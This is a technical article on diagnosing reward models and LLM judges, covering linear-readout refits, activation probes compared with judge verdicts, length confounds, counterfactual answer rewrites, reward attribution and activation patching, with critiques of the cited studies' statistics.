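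The same check on the Waterbirds results is more favourable. Among birds on land, average accuracy over waterbirds and landbirds rose from 86.2% to 94.1%, so the readout became better at telling them apart. Developers should make this comparison for any classifier, holding the spurious feature fixed and averaging over the labels. The problem doesn't arise when a reward model is used for pairwise comparisons, because b cancels.

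The skin results also suggest that the new readout still uses the patch. A readout that ignored patches should do about equally well with and without them, but this one did much better with them on both kinds of lesion. This may be because pasted patches look different from photographed ones, so the readout could learn that one kind means malignant and the other benign. A developer who edits answers to create a missing group runs the same risk, because the readout may learn to detect the editing.

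Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. In their activation maps, some of the neurons with large weights after the refit responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Changing such a neuron's weight can't recover the lesion information lost when a patch is present. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

### When training doesn't encode the core feature

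The vehicle images showed that a refit can fail because the network never learned the core feature well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, derive a condition for this in a simple linear network. In their model, the label y equals a core signal plus noise with variance η²_core. During training, the spurious feature equals y plus noise with variance η²_spu. At test time it is only noise. The training loss is lowest when the network puts this share of its weight on the core feature:

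α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

α is 0.8 when the standard deviation of the core noise is half that of the spurious noise, and 0.2 when it is twice as large. The network learns features that mix the core and spurious features in roughly these proportions. A refit then has to scale the mixture up to restore the core signal, which also scales up the spurious noise.

Ye and colleagues prove that when η_core < η_spu, the refitted error after long enough training is at most (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) times the lowest possible error, a bound of 1.25 times in the first example. When η_core > η_spu, they prove that the error can stay well above the minimum.

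They tested the prediction by flipping some of the labels in Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images. They refit the last layer on both the trained network and its ImageNet starting point, then compared the results. With no flipped labels, training on Waterbirds improved the refit's worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% flipped, training reduced that accuracy by 5.5 points, and it was already harmful with 6% flipped. On their version of Dominoes, with vehicles as the core feature, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. Both refits used equally noisy labels and the test labels were clean, so the losses came from the encoder.

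Noisy labels can therefore make a feature partly missing when it would otherwise only have been ignored. As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose freezing some of the pretrained features before training the rest. With 10% of Waterbirds labels flipped, this raised the refit's worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 92.4%.

If a judge was trained only briefly, a failed refit might only mean that training stopped too soon. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten inputs (the core feature), and the spurious feature was the product of four others, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The networks generally took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With unlimited fresh data, they still learned the core feature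 perfectly, even when the spurious one agreed with the label 99% of the time.

In these networks, separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and the refit worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. The spurious neurons didn't change, so a probe would still find the spurious feature after a successful refit. The mixed neurons in the skin classifier suggest that larger networks may not separate features this cleanly.

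### Three frozen reward models

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences from HelpSteer3, a dataset of paired answers, and then used it to label more pairs for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

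They trained the larger model in three ways. The first used the weak labels alone. The second added a loss that rewards confident predictions. The third, called ANCHOR, added a penalty for moving the final layer's activations on the answer away from those of the pretrained model. They then froze all three reward models and fitted the same kind of linear probe to each, using HelpSteer3's original preference labels. They did not train the probes on the other two datasets. In the table, the first figure is the probe's accuracy and the second is the accuracy of the reward model's own readout.

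| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | 71.1% / 75.7% | 55.1% / 54.4% | 69.3% / 68.7% |
| With confidence loss | 70.2% / 71.9% | 59.0% / 61.0% | 70.1% / 71.5% |
| ANCHOR | 75.2% / 77.6% | 60.0% / 61.2% | 70.3% / 71.8% |

The probe on the ANCHOR model beat the one on the first model by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback gain is about 16 of 1,728 test pairs. If the two probes ranked a fifth of the pairs differently, the standard error would be about 19 pairs, so this gain could easily be chance. The other two gains are less likely to be chance, although the paper doesn't report how much the probes' results vary across repeated training runs.

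This comparison between encoders suggests that a linear readout can use preference information more easily from ANCHOR's representation, but it gives no evidence that any of the three models ignores a feature. Such evidence would require the probe to beat the model's own readout, and the probe did worse in seven of the nine cases. This is surprising, because the probe was trained on the original labels and the model's readout on the weaker model's labels. If both apply a linear layer to the same activations, a well-fitted probe should do at least about as well as the existing readout on HelpSteer3, so better probes were probably possible. HelpSteer3 has only about 17,700 training pairs, so a probe with thousands of weights could have overfitted.

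The result also doesn't show which features account for the gains. As the paper acknowledges, a probe for overall preference doesn't separate refusals, verbosity or other attributes. Length alone could explain much of the result on Anthropic Helpful. The longer answer is preferred in 59% of that dataset's pairs, so always choosing it would score about as well as the ANCHOR probe, which scores 60%. On HelpSteer3 the same rule would score about 56%, far below the probe's 75%, so the probe must have used other features there.

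A developer could test whether the readout gives length too much weight by refitting it on balanced data. The data would contain equal numbers of pairs where the preferred answer is longer and where it is shorter, and the readout would be refit on the differences between the two answers' representations. The sizes of the length gaps should match too, since equal numbers aren't enough if the preferred answers are 300 words longer in one group and 20 words shorter in the other. If the gaps are then symmetric around zero and unrelated to the other features, the loss is lowest with no weight on length. If accuracy rises on held-out pairs where the better answer is shorter, and falls by less on the rest, the old readout gave length too much weight relative to features that h already contained, though some of those, such as formatting, could also be spurious.

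## Comparing an LLM judge's verdict with its internal states

An LLM judge's readout usually comes from general next-word prediction, so its activations may well hold information about quality that the verdict doesn't reflect. A developer can test this by training a probe to predict the human label from the activations just before the verdict, then comparing the probe's accuracy with the verdict's on the same pairs.

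In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared models' verdicts with their internal states, using 64 open-weight models of 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. They studied 50 LLM judges in detail, used five larger LLM judges only to check the effect of scale, and included nine reward models. Eight of their 14 datasets consist of paired answers with the preferred one marked, and they used the other six for narrower analyses.

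### Several readings of one frozen judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each pair of answers through the judge twice, once in each order. The raw verdict is what a user would see from a single run. The order-averaged verdict combines both runs, which cancels any constant preference for the answer that comes first.

They also trained two probes on the activations just before the verdict. The first uses the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to each layer as if it were the last, giving a provisional verdict per layer. A logistic regression fits a weight for each layer's verdict. The second probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers.

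The lens probe was compared with simpler fixes on six judges and four benchmarks, with the same 256 human labels given to every method. Average accuracy was 56.8% for the raw verdict, 58.1% for the majority of five sampled verdicts, 60.0% for the order-averaged verdict, 61.7% with a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, and 68.2% for the probe. The comparison is less fair than the equal label budget suggests, because only the probe learns from the labels. It can pick up facts about a benchmark, such as that shorter answers usually win, that the verdict-based methods have no chance to learn.

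A probe can also work without labels. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) completed each judging prompt in two ways, once stating that Choice 1 was better and once that Choice 2 was. They subtracted one version's final-token activations from the other's, which removes most of what the two prompts share, and took the direction in which these differences vary most as the judge's preference. Across four model families, this unlabelled probe agreed with human raters better than prompted judging did in all but one case. Probes trained on 5,000 labels did better still. The unlabelled probe's result is harder to attribute to a shortcut learned from labels, but the direction of greatest variation could still track response length.

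The comparison also depends on how the verdict is calculated. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, on Yelp reviews, the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the judge's probabilities, tracked human ratings better than a trained probe did. A probe that beats the judge's single most likely rating but not this average may be recovering information that the output probabilities already contain.

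### How much of the LLMBar gap is length

Mukherjee and Sitaram found the largest gap on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer was designed to look better on the surface. The 50 judges' verdicts, averaged over answer order, matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the lens probe and 84.6% for the probe on the activations. On the easier part, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

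But always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. A probe that decoded only length would therefore close most of the gap, making it look as if the judge had ignored a lot of information about quality.

To remove this shortcut, Mukherjee and Sitaram residualised the activations. They described each pair by nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and used linear regression to predict the activations from them. With s for the surface features and B for the fitted coefficients, the probe then sees only the remainder:

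h̃ = h − Bs

On this remainder, the activation probe scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for the same procedure with shuffled labels. The lens probe scored 61.0%, compared with 50.0% with shuffled labels. Residualised probes beat their shuffled controls for all 50 judges.

The apparent gap of 39 points thus shrinks to 23. Even 23 may be too high, because the probe can't use length, while length still biases the verdict. Reversing every verdict would raise accuracy from 45.6% to 54.4% without adding information about quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested the probe and the verdict under the same conditions, on a subset balanced for length. The probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict 48.2%, a gap of about 20 points.

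The balanced subset is also useful because linear residualisation can miss part of a surface feature. For example, if the labels depend on which answer is shorter but not on the size of the difference, the remainder may still contain information about which is shorter. Neither check covers unmeasured features, such as a confident tone, and residualisation may also have removed some real information about quality. For LLMBar, the most likely diagnosis is still that these judges ignore one or more features that predict quality, though the probe doesn't identify which ones.

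### Eight benchmarks read as diagnoses

The same comparison on all eight benchmarks gives quite different results. The table shows average accuracy over the 50 judges.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Raw verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
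| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The lens probe beats the raw verdict by about 12 points on average across the benchmarks, but it beats the order-averaged verdict by only 7. Much of its advantage on the easier sets therefore comes from running the judge in both orders, which requires no labels or activations.

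On RewardBench 2, length alone beat both probes, so the raw gap between the probes and the judges' verdicts is poor evidence that the judges ignore anything except length. After length was residualised out, the probe still beat its shuffled control by 8.6 points, so the judges probably ignore some other content too.

On MT-Bench, the raters agreed with one another 64.6% of the time. If each label is one rater's vote, the best possible accuracy is between 64.6% and 77.0%, by the label ceiling formula given earlier. The activation probe's accuracy of 75.6% is near the top of that range, so little of the remaining error on this benchmark can come from missing features.

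On JudgeBench, by contrast, the verdict and both probes score close to 55%. Either the judges don't encode what separates the better answer from the worse one, or they encode it in a form that these small linear probes can't use. Mukherjee and Sitaram also fine-tuned four of the judges with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model. With 256 labels, LoRA and the probe both scored 53.7% on JudgeBench, while the raw verdict scored 54.7%. These results are consistent with a missing feature, though 256 labels may be too few to teach a judge to solve harder problems.

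Judges' activations on JudgeBench do carry other information about the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used a probe to predict whether swapping the two answers would change which one a judge preferred. On 534 JudgeBench pairs and four small judges, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUROC of a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, verdict probabilities, initial choice and the answers' lengths. The verdicts were 60–69% accurate on pairs where the swap didn't change the judge's preference and 47–51% accurate where it did. So if a probe fails to find the right answer, that may only mean the right answer is hard to decode from the activations.

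On HH-RLHF, the lens probe did 1.9 points worse than the final layer's order-averaged verdict, even though that verdict is among its inputs. With enough labels, the probe should do at least as well as the verdict, so imperfect fitting can hide a gain of about that size. It could also hide a small gain on JudgeBench.

The discrepancy was larger on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. In the LoRA experiment, the raw verdict scored 66.7%, the probe 59.2% and the fine-tuned judge 75.3%. Limited changes inside the judge improved it, so either the relevant information was nearly available or the probe was badly fitted. Without the fine-tuning result, a developer might have concluded that the judge lacked the relevant features.

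### The surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a surface-confound score to predict when a probe will beat the judge's verdict. The score, listed in the table as "length alone", is the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that predicts the benchmark's labels from only the answers' lengths. A developer can compute it before looking at any activations, and they suggest that probing is worthwhile when the score is about 75% or more.

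Across the eight benchmarks, the score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the raw verdict. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. The second run used the same benchmarks, so it checks for random variation but doesn't test the rule on new data.

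The correlation also has a simpler explanation. If a probe decoded only length, its accuracy on each benchmark would equal the surface-confound score, and its gain would be that score minus the raw verdict's accuracy. Using the table's figures, we get a rank correlation of 0.93 between this gain and the score. We should therefore expect a correlation of about 0.90 even if the probes recovered no content. A better test would use the gains of residualised probes.

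On MT-Bench and the easy part of RewardBench, the probes beat both length alone and the order-averaged verdict. Even there, they may just be correcting the verdict for its length bias. A developer could check this by fitting a logistic regression with the order-averaged verdict and the length difference as inputs, and seeing whether the probes still beat it.

The same doubt applies to some of the practical gains. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on LLMBar pairs, using the probe's verdicts as preference labels. The trained model picked the better answer in 78.7% of 80 held-out pairs, compared with 46.3% after training on the judge's verdicts and 82.5% after training on human labels. They used the probe without residualisation, and a model that had only learned to prefer short answers could have scored about as well. On RewardBench 2, the gain was at most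 about 3 points.

A probe trained on one benchmark doesn't work reliably on another. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 29 points lower than the verdict's, which would put it well below 50%. A probe that had learned only general features of quality shouldn't do worse than guessing, so this one had probably learned something specific to LLMBar that favored the wrong answers on RewardBench 2.

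### Two rubric tasks with no gain

If surface differences between two answers cause the gap, it should disappear when the judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of answers in Indian languages that people had graded against a rubric. They used 80 answers from each set, with 50 judges on Samiksha and 44 on Pariksha. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human grades.

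| Dataset | Judge's own score | Best layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

The probe gave no improvement, as they had predicted, but this only weakly supports their explanation because the judge's own score had almost no relation to the human grades either. If the output stage were passing on useful information, both the score and the probe should track the grades. Neither does, which could come from missing features, noisy grades or prompts that the judges handled badly. A probe trained on fewer than 80 answers could also miss a real but modest relation.

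Near-zero correlations aren't typical of LLM judges on this kind of task. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 judges on two Indic benchmarks. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with humans 58–66% as much as humans agreed with each other. The judges agreed with each other about as much as humans did, so comparing the judges with each other wouldn't have revealed the shortfall.

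Other researchers have found that using internal states improves judges' scores for single answers. LAGER (Lai et al., 2025) combines the scores implied by different layers of a frozen judge, which improved correlation with human ratings. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe LAGER as training-free, but *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) lists 1,000 labelled training items for it. To reconcile LAGER's gains with their own result, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that internal states help whenever the output stage introduces the error. Badly calibrated score probabilities could introduce such an error even when length plays no part.

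### Interventions on 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 judges during a run to find out what affects the verdict. In one experiment, they replaced a layer's activations with those from a run with the two answers swapped. The earliest layer where this usually changed the verdict was about 58% of the way through the network. They couldn't read the final verdict with the logit lens until about 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the edit worked at an earlier layer than the lens.

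These depths are approximate, since the researchers tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The result suggests that middle layers already contain the information that determines the verdict, in a form that the unembedding can't yet decode. That information may not be about quality, because swapping the answers changes whether the first is longer as well as whether it is better. A judge that relied entirely on length would respond to the same edit.

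Other edits targeted specific biases. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling the heads with the most influence on position bias reduced that bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Removing a direction for length from the activations changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

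Removing the length direction did not change the judges' agreement with human labels. If the judges had given content enough weight but let length override it, removing that direction should have made them more accurate. It seems more likely that they give content too little weight even without the influence of length. If so, a new readout would have to increase the weight on content as well as reduce the weight on length.

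Direct logit attribution, which credits each component with what it adds directly to the verdict, was a poor guide to these effects. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with a ranking based on the effect of disabling them. It missed about 82% of the biased effect, because that share passed through other components before reaching the verdict.

On a 24-billion-parameter judge, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe scored 75.3% on 590 held-out pairs, compared with 70.0% for the original judge and 65.9% after full fine-tuning on the same 3,349 labels. They don't claim that a probe beats fine-tuning in general. They tried only one fine-tuning recipe and didn't tune its settings, and LoRA beat the probe on average in their smaller comparison. They also leave open whether the judges used the information the probes recovered.

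### A second probe for the judge's own answer

When a probe for the right answer fails, the cause could be the activations or the probing method. Training a second probe on the same activations to predict the model's own answer helps to distinguish the two. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained such pairs of probes on language models answering multiple-choice questions in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. The probes for the model's own answer were often more than 90% accurate. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of the probe for the right answer, and shows how often the two chose the same option.

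| Benchmark and model | Model's accuracy | Probe's gain | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | +21.3 points | 61.8% |
| BBQ-Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | +29.3 points | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | +2.5 points | 60.3% |
| MMLU STEM, Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.2% | +0.2 points | 89.7% |

On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the model seems not to use information it has. On the science questions in MMLU, the probe's answers mostly match the model's, including its mistakes, so the knowledge is probably missing or hard to decode.

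Disagreement between the probe and the model doesn't by itself show that the model has knowledge it isn't using. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they chose differently on 39.7% of questions, but the probe was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate. This means the probe was right and the model wrong on at most 21.1% of questions, so the probe was wrong in at least about 47% of their disagreements.

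Some of the probe's gain on BBQ, a test of social bias, may come from learning from its training labels that "undetermined" is a common answer. That option is correct for about half of the questions, but Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time across the two BBQ sets. Learning how common it is can't explain all of the gain, because always choosing it would score only about 50%. Adjusting Llama's preference for "undetermined" would still be a useful baseline.

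For an LLM judge, the developer would train a quality probe to predict the human label and a verdict probe to predict the judge's verdict, using the same activations and the same number of examples. If the verdict probe succeeds and the quality probe fails, the method can recover some information from that layer, which makes a missing feature more plausible. The quality probe may still need more training examples, though, because the verdict is closer to the output and usually easier to decode. If both probes succeed, the developer would examine the pairs on which their predictions differ, because on the other pairs the quality probe may just be detecting the judge's verdict.

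### Probing only the model's mistakes

A more demanding test is to look for the right answer in the model's internal states on trials the model got wrong. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) did this with a memory task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. One prompt, for example, set KEY1 to "apple", added filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", added more filler and asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20.0% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it named another of about 50 candidate words. A probe trained on those errors recovered the right word from the final layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

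With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. The model's errors look the same at both distances, but a linear readout recovers the right word less often at the longer one. In a harder version, where the prompt changed the value of a single key several times and then asked for the first value, the probe's accuracy fell from 35.4% to 12.4%.

A developer can't apply this method directly to a judge that picks between two answers. Whenever such a judge is wrong, the right answer is the one it rejected, so a probe trained only on its errors could score 100% by reading the verdict and reversing it, without any information about quality. With 50 candidates, a probe couldn't score 100% this way, because ruling out the model's wrong answer leaves 49 others.

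To avoid this problem, the developer can train the probe on all pairs and report its accuracy separately for the pairs the judge got right and the pairs it got wrong. A probe that only reverses the verdict would fail on every pair the judge got right. The original method works better for a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10, because knowing that a score is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

### Sham directions, random directions and another way to ask

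Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested whether a direction decoded from a model's internal states was specific to the information they wanted. They asked eight language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, including 80 where the prompt contradicted common sense, for instance by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained probes on the models' internal states using only questions where the prompt and common sense agreed. On the 80 contradictory questions, the probes were at least 96.9% accurate, while the models' Yes or No answers were 35.0–52.5% accurate.

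The sham control repeated the whole fitting procedure on questions about made-up words, and the random control used the same number of random directions. The experiment then removed each set of directions from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how differently the model responded to 30 pairs of prompts with opposite right answers. Removing the directions fitted to the real questions reduced this difference by 96.3%. Removing the sham directions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing the random ones changed it by only 0.7%.

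The sham direction is a more informative control than the random direction because it accounts for the form the questions share as well as the size of the edit. Its effect of nearly a third suggests that some of the 96.3% comes from the wording. To build a sham for a judge, a researcher could fit the same probe to answer pairs that differ in format but not in quality.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original probe partly confounds the causal direction with the form of the question. When they wrote stricter questions that separated causation from correlation, the probe on a 14-billion-parameter model and the model's own Yes or No answers were both right every time. This result supports the probe but shows no gap between the probe and the model's answers.

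Their simplest test, which needs no activations, gave the 7-billion-parameter model the same information but asked it to choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 26.3% for the ordinary yes-or-no question, so the model could evidently use the information when asked differently. Before training any probe, a developer can test a judge the same way by rewording the request for a verdict and checking whether accuracy on the same pairs rises.

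## Testing which features the score depends on

Probes and refits show what a readout could extract from the judge's representation. To find out what the existing score depends on, the developer has to change a feature, either in the text of the answer or in the judge's activations, and see whether the score changes.

### Editing one feature of an answer

To test factual accuracy, the developer could take the longer mitochondria answer, replace the false claim with a true one of the same length, and score both versions. Over many such pairs, with y₁ for the version that has the feature and y₀ for the version that lacks it, the feature's effect is

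effect = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

A small effect is a fault only if the feature matters to raters, so raters should compare the same two versions. If a share p of them prefers y₁, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a matching score difference of log(p / (1 − p)). When 80% prefer the accurate version, its score should be 1.39 higher. A judge that scores it only 0.20 higher, which corresponds to a 55% preference, responds to accuracy about a seventh as strongly as raters do. The comparison depends on the scale of the scores, so the developer should fit a scaling factor first.

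In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared judges with raters in this way on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs in which one version had more of it, and took the majority vote of three raters on each pair. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges. The judges' preferences conflicted with the raters' majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models conflicted with it more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time on list formatting. The LLM judges preferred the more sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, while raters chose it about half the time.

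The conflict rate alone doesn't show that a judge gives a feature the wrong weight. Two judges could each prefer the sycophantic version in half of the pairs and still disagree on every pair. The reward models preferred sycophantic answers about as often as raters did, but often disagreed with raters about which ones. Noisy votes or other differences between the two versions could explain those disagreements. The LLM judges' result on sycophancy is better evidence of a wrong weight, because their overall rate was far from the raters'.

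### When the edit changes something else

A few features can be added without changing the answer itself. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) appended to each answer a note claiming that most earlier reviewers had found it unhelpful. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. But a note claiming that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the scores, by about 0.46 points on average. Some of the first effect may therefore come from the presence of any such note. Adding a neutral note would help to test this.

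Testing most features requires rewriting the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of text intractable and approximates them by asking a language model to change one attribute and as little else as possible. Language models often make other changes anyway.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that they no longer began with one. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

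Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, but the typos stayed corrected, and the score remained at −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the right answer. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that adds the feature and Re(y, 0) is one that removes it, the estimate for an answer that has the feature is

r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

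This estimate stayed near zero across the dataset, however many typos they added. Comparing originals with single rewrites gave an increasingly negative effect as the typos increased, and so did comparing original reviews that began with a vowel to those that didn't.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for factual errors, because correcting an error may require an explanation, while inserting one can take a single word. If corrections make answers longer and the judge scores longer answers higher, the second rewrite won't cancel that difference.

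There is some evidence that it matters whether an edit adds or removes a feature. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated ordinary language-model rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. This is a reason to report the effects of adding and removing a feature separately, although the ratings don't measure unwanted changes directly. The effects could differ even with perfect edits, because a judge may penalise a new error more than it rewards a correction.

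The feature being tested also depends on the wording of the rewriting instruction. An instruction to make an answer longer can produce padding or useful detail, and a judge could reasonably score these differently. On real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects with double rewrites than when they compared ordinary long and short answers. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of the simpler comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewrites, but their judges still preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, so some judges show length bias even after this correction.

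### Dividing a reward into parts

In a reward model with a linear readout, the developer can also calculate how much each component adds to the score. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, made up of its attention heads, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. The representation at the last token is therefore the sum of the token's embedding e and the outputs aₗ and mₗ of every layer's attention and MLP:

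h = e + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

Substituting this into r = w·h + b gives

r = w·e + Σₗ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Each term is a component's attribution. For a pair of answers, the developer subtracts one set of attributions from the other, and b cancels. Stopping the sum after layer l gives the reward lens, a provisional score for that layer:

lensₗ = w·hₗ + b

The *reward-lens* study, published in April 2026, applied both methods to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the lens difference between the two answers reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of pair, and varied much more between pairs. Skywork's earlier layers may already hold information about quality in directions that w doesn't read, so the late rise doesn't show that the model computes quality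 late.

The sum is exact only if it includes every step before the readout. Both models normalise the final vector, dividing it by its overall size and rescaling each coordinate. The split remains exact if the developer applies the same division and rescaling to each term, but *reward-lens* leaves the normalisation out of its projections. ArmoRM also combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. *reward-lens* uses the plain average of the 19 weight vectors instead, so its attributions for ArmoRM don't add up to the score the model gives.

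### Copying activations between answers

Unlike attribution, which leaves the judge's computation unchanged, activation patching changes one component's activation and measures the result. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as three runs. The first two process different inputs and save their activations. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a single component's activation with the one saved from the other run.

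With a preferred and a rejected answer, patching can go in either direction:

1. Copying from the rejected answer into the preferred answer's run tests necessity. If the score falls, the original activation was needed for the high score.
2. Copying from the preferred answer into the rejected answer's run tests sufficiency. If the score rises, that activation is enough to raise it by itself.

Dividing the change by the original score difference shows what share of the preference depends on that component. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention components each detect a factual error, and later layers lower the score if either one does. Replacing one component's activation on the inaccurate answer with its activation on the accurate answer doesn't raise the score, because the other component still detects the error. But copying either component's activation from the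 inaccurate answer to the accurate one lowers the score.

Patching identifies a component that carries some difference between the answers. Linking that component to a particular feature requires answers that differ only in that feature. Answers with the same number of tokens also help, because each activation then goes to the matching position.

### Why attribution and patching disagree

In the *reward-lens* study, the last MLP had one of the ten largest attributions in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for each of three kinds of pair and both models. Patching gave a different ranking. On a Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but near-zero patching effects, while the first two MLPs had the largest patching effects (30.31 and 11.53). On a correctness pair, middle attention layers had the largest patching effects. The table gives the rank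 correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the patching effects across 64 components.

| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The study patched only one preference pair per dimension, so each mean comes from three pairs. Its p-values treat the 64 components as independent observations and don't test whether other pairs would give similar results.

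Even when the components' attributions sum exactly to the score, they can fail to predict the effect of removing a component, because the components depend on one another. Suppose an early MLP detects a factual error and records it in a direction perpendicular to w, so its attribution is zero. A later MLP reads that record and lowers the score by 2, so its attribution is −2. If we remove the early MLP's output, the later MLP no longer lowers the score, so the score rises by 2 even though the early MLP's attribution was zero.

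Redundancy can have the opposite result. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score, and a later one adds 3 only when the first hasn't. The first has an attribution of 3 and the second has none, but removing the first leaves the score unchanged because the second then adds the 3 instead. Nonlinear steps in the network, such as the MLPs and the calculation of attention weights, make both patterns possible.

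Redundancy, the study's explanation for the weak effects of late MLPs, can't explain the weak effect of the last one. Only the normalisation and the readout come after it, so no later component can compensate. If the 5.60 is the difference between the two answers, replacing the last MLP's output at the final token should change the score by roughly that much.

A more likely explanation is that the library copies activations only for the positions that both texts have. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activation, and patching the last MLP at earlier positions can't affect the score. If the rejected answer is longer, the preferred answer's final token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected one. In either case, patching doesn't test the quantity that attribution measures. The study doesn't report how long the answers in the three pairs were,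 so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The large effects in early layers also need a control. The first MLP's effect of 30.31 is nearly five times Skywork's average score difference of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. Copying a first-layer output computed for one set of words into the positions of different words may garble the model's representation of the text. A developer could estimate this damage by patching in activations from another good answer to the same prompt.

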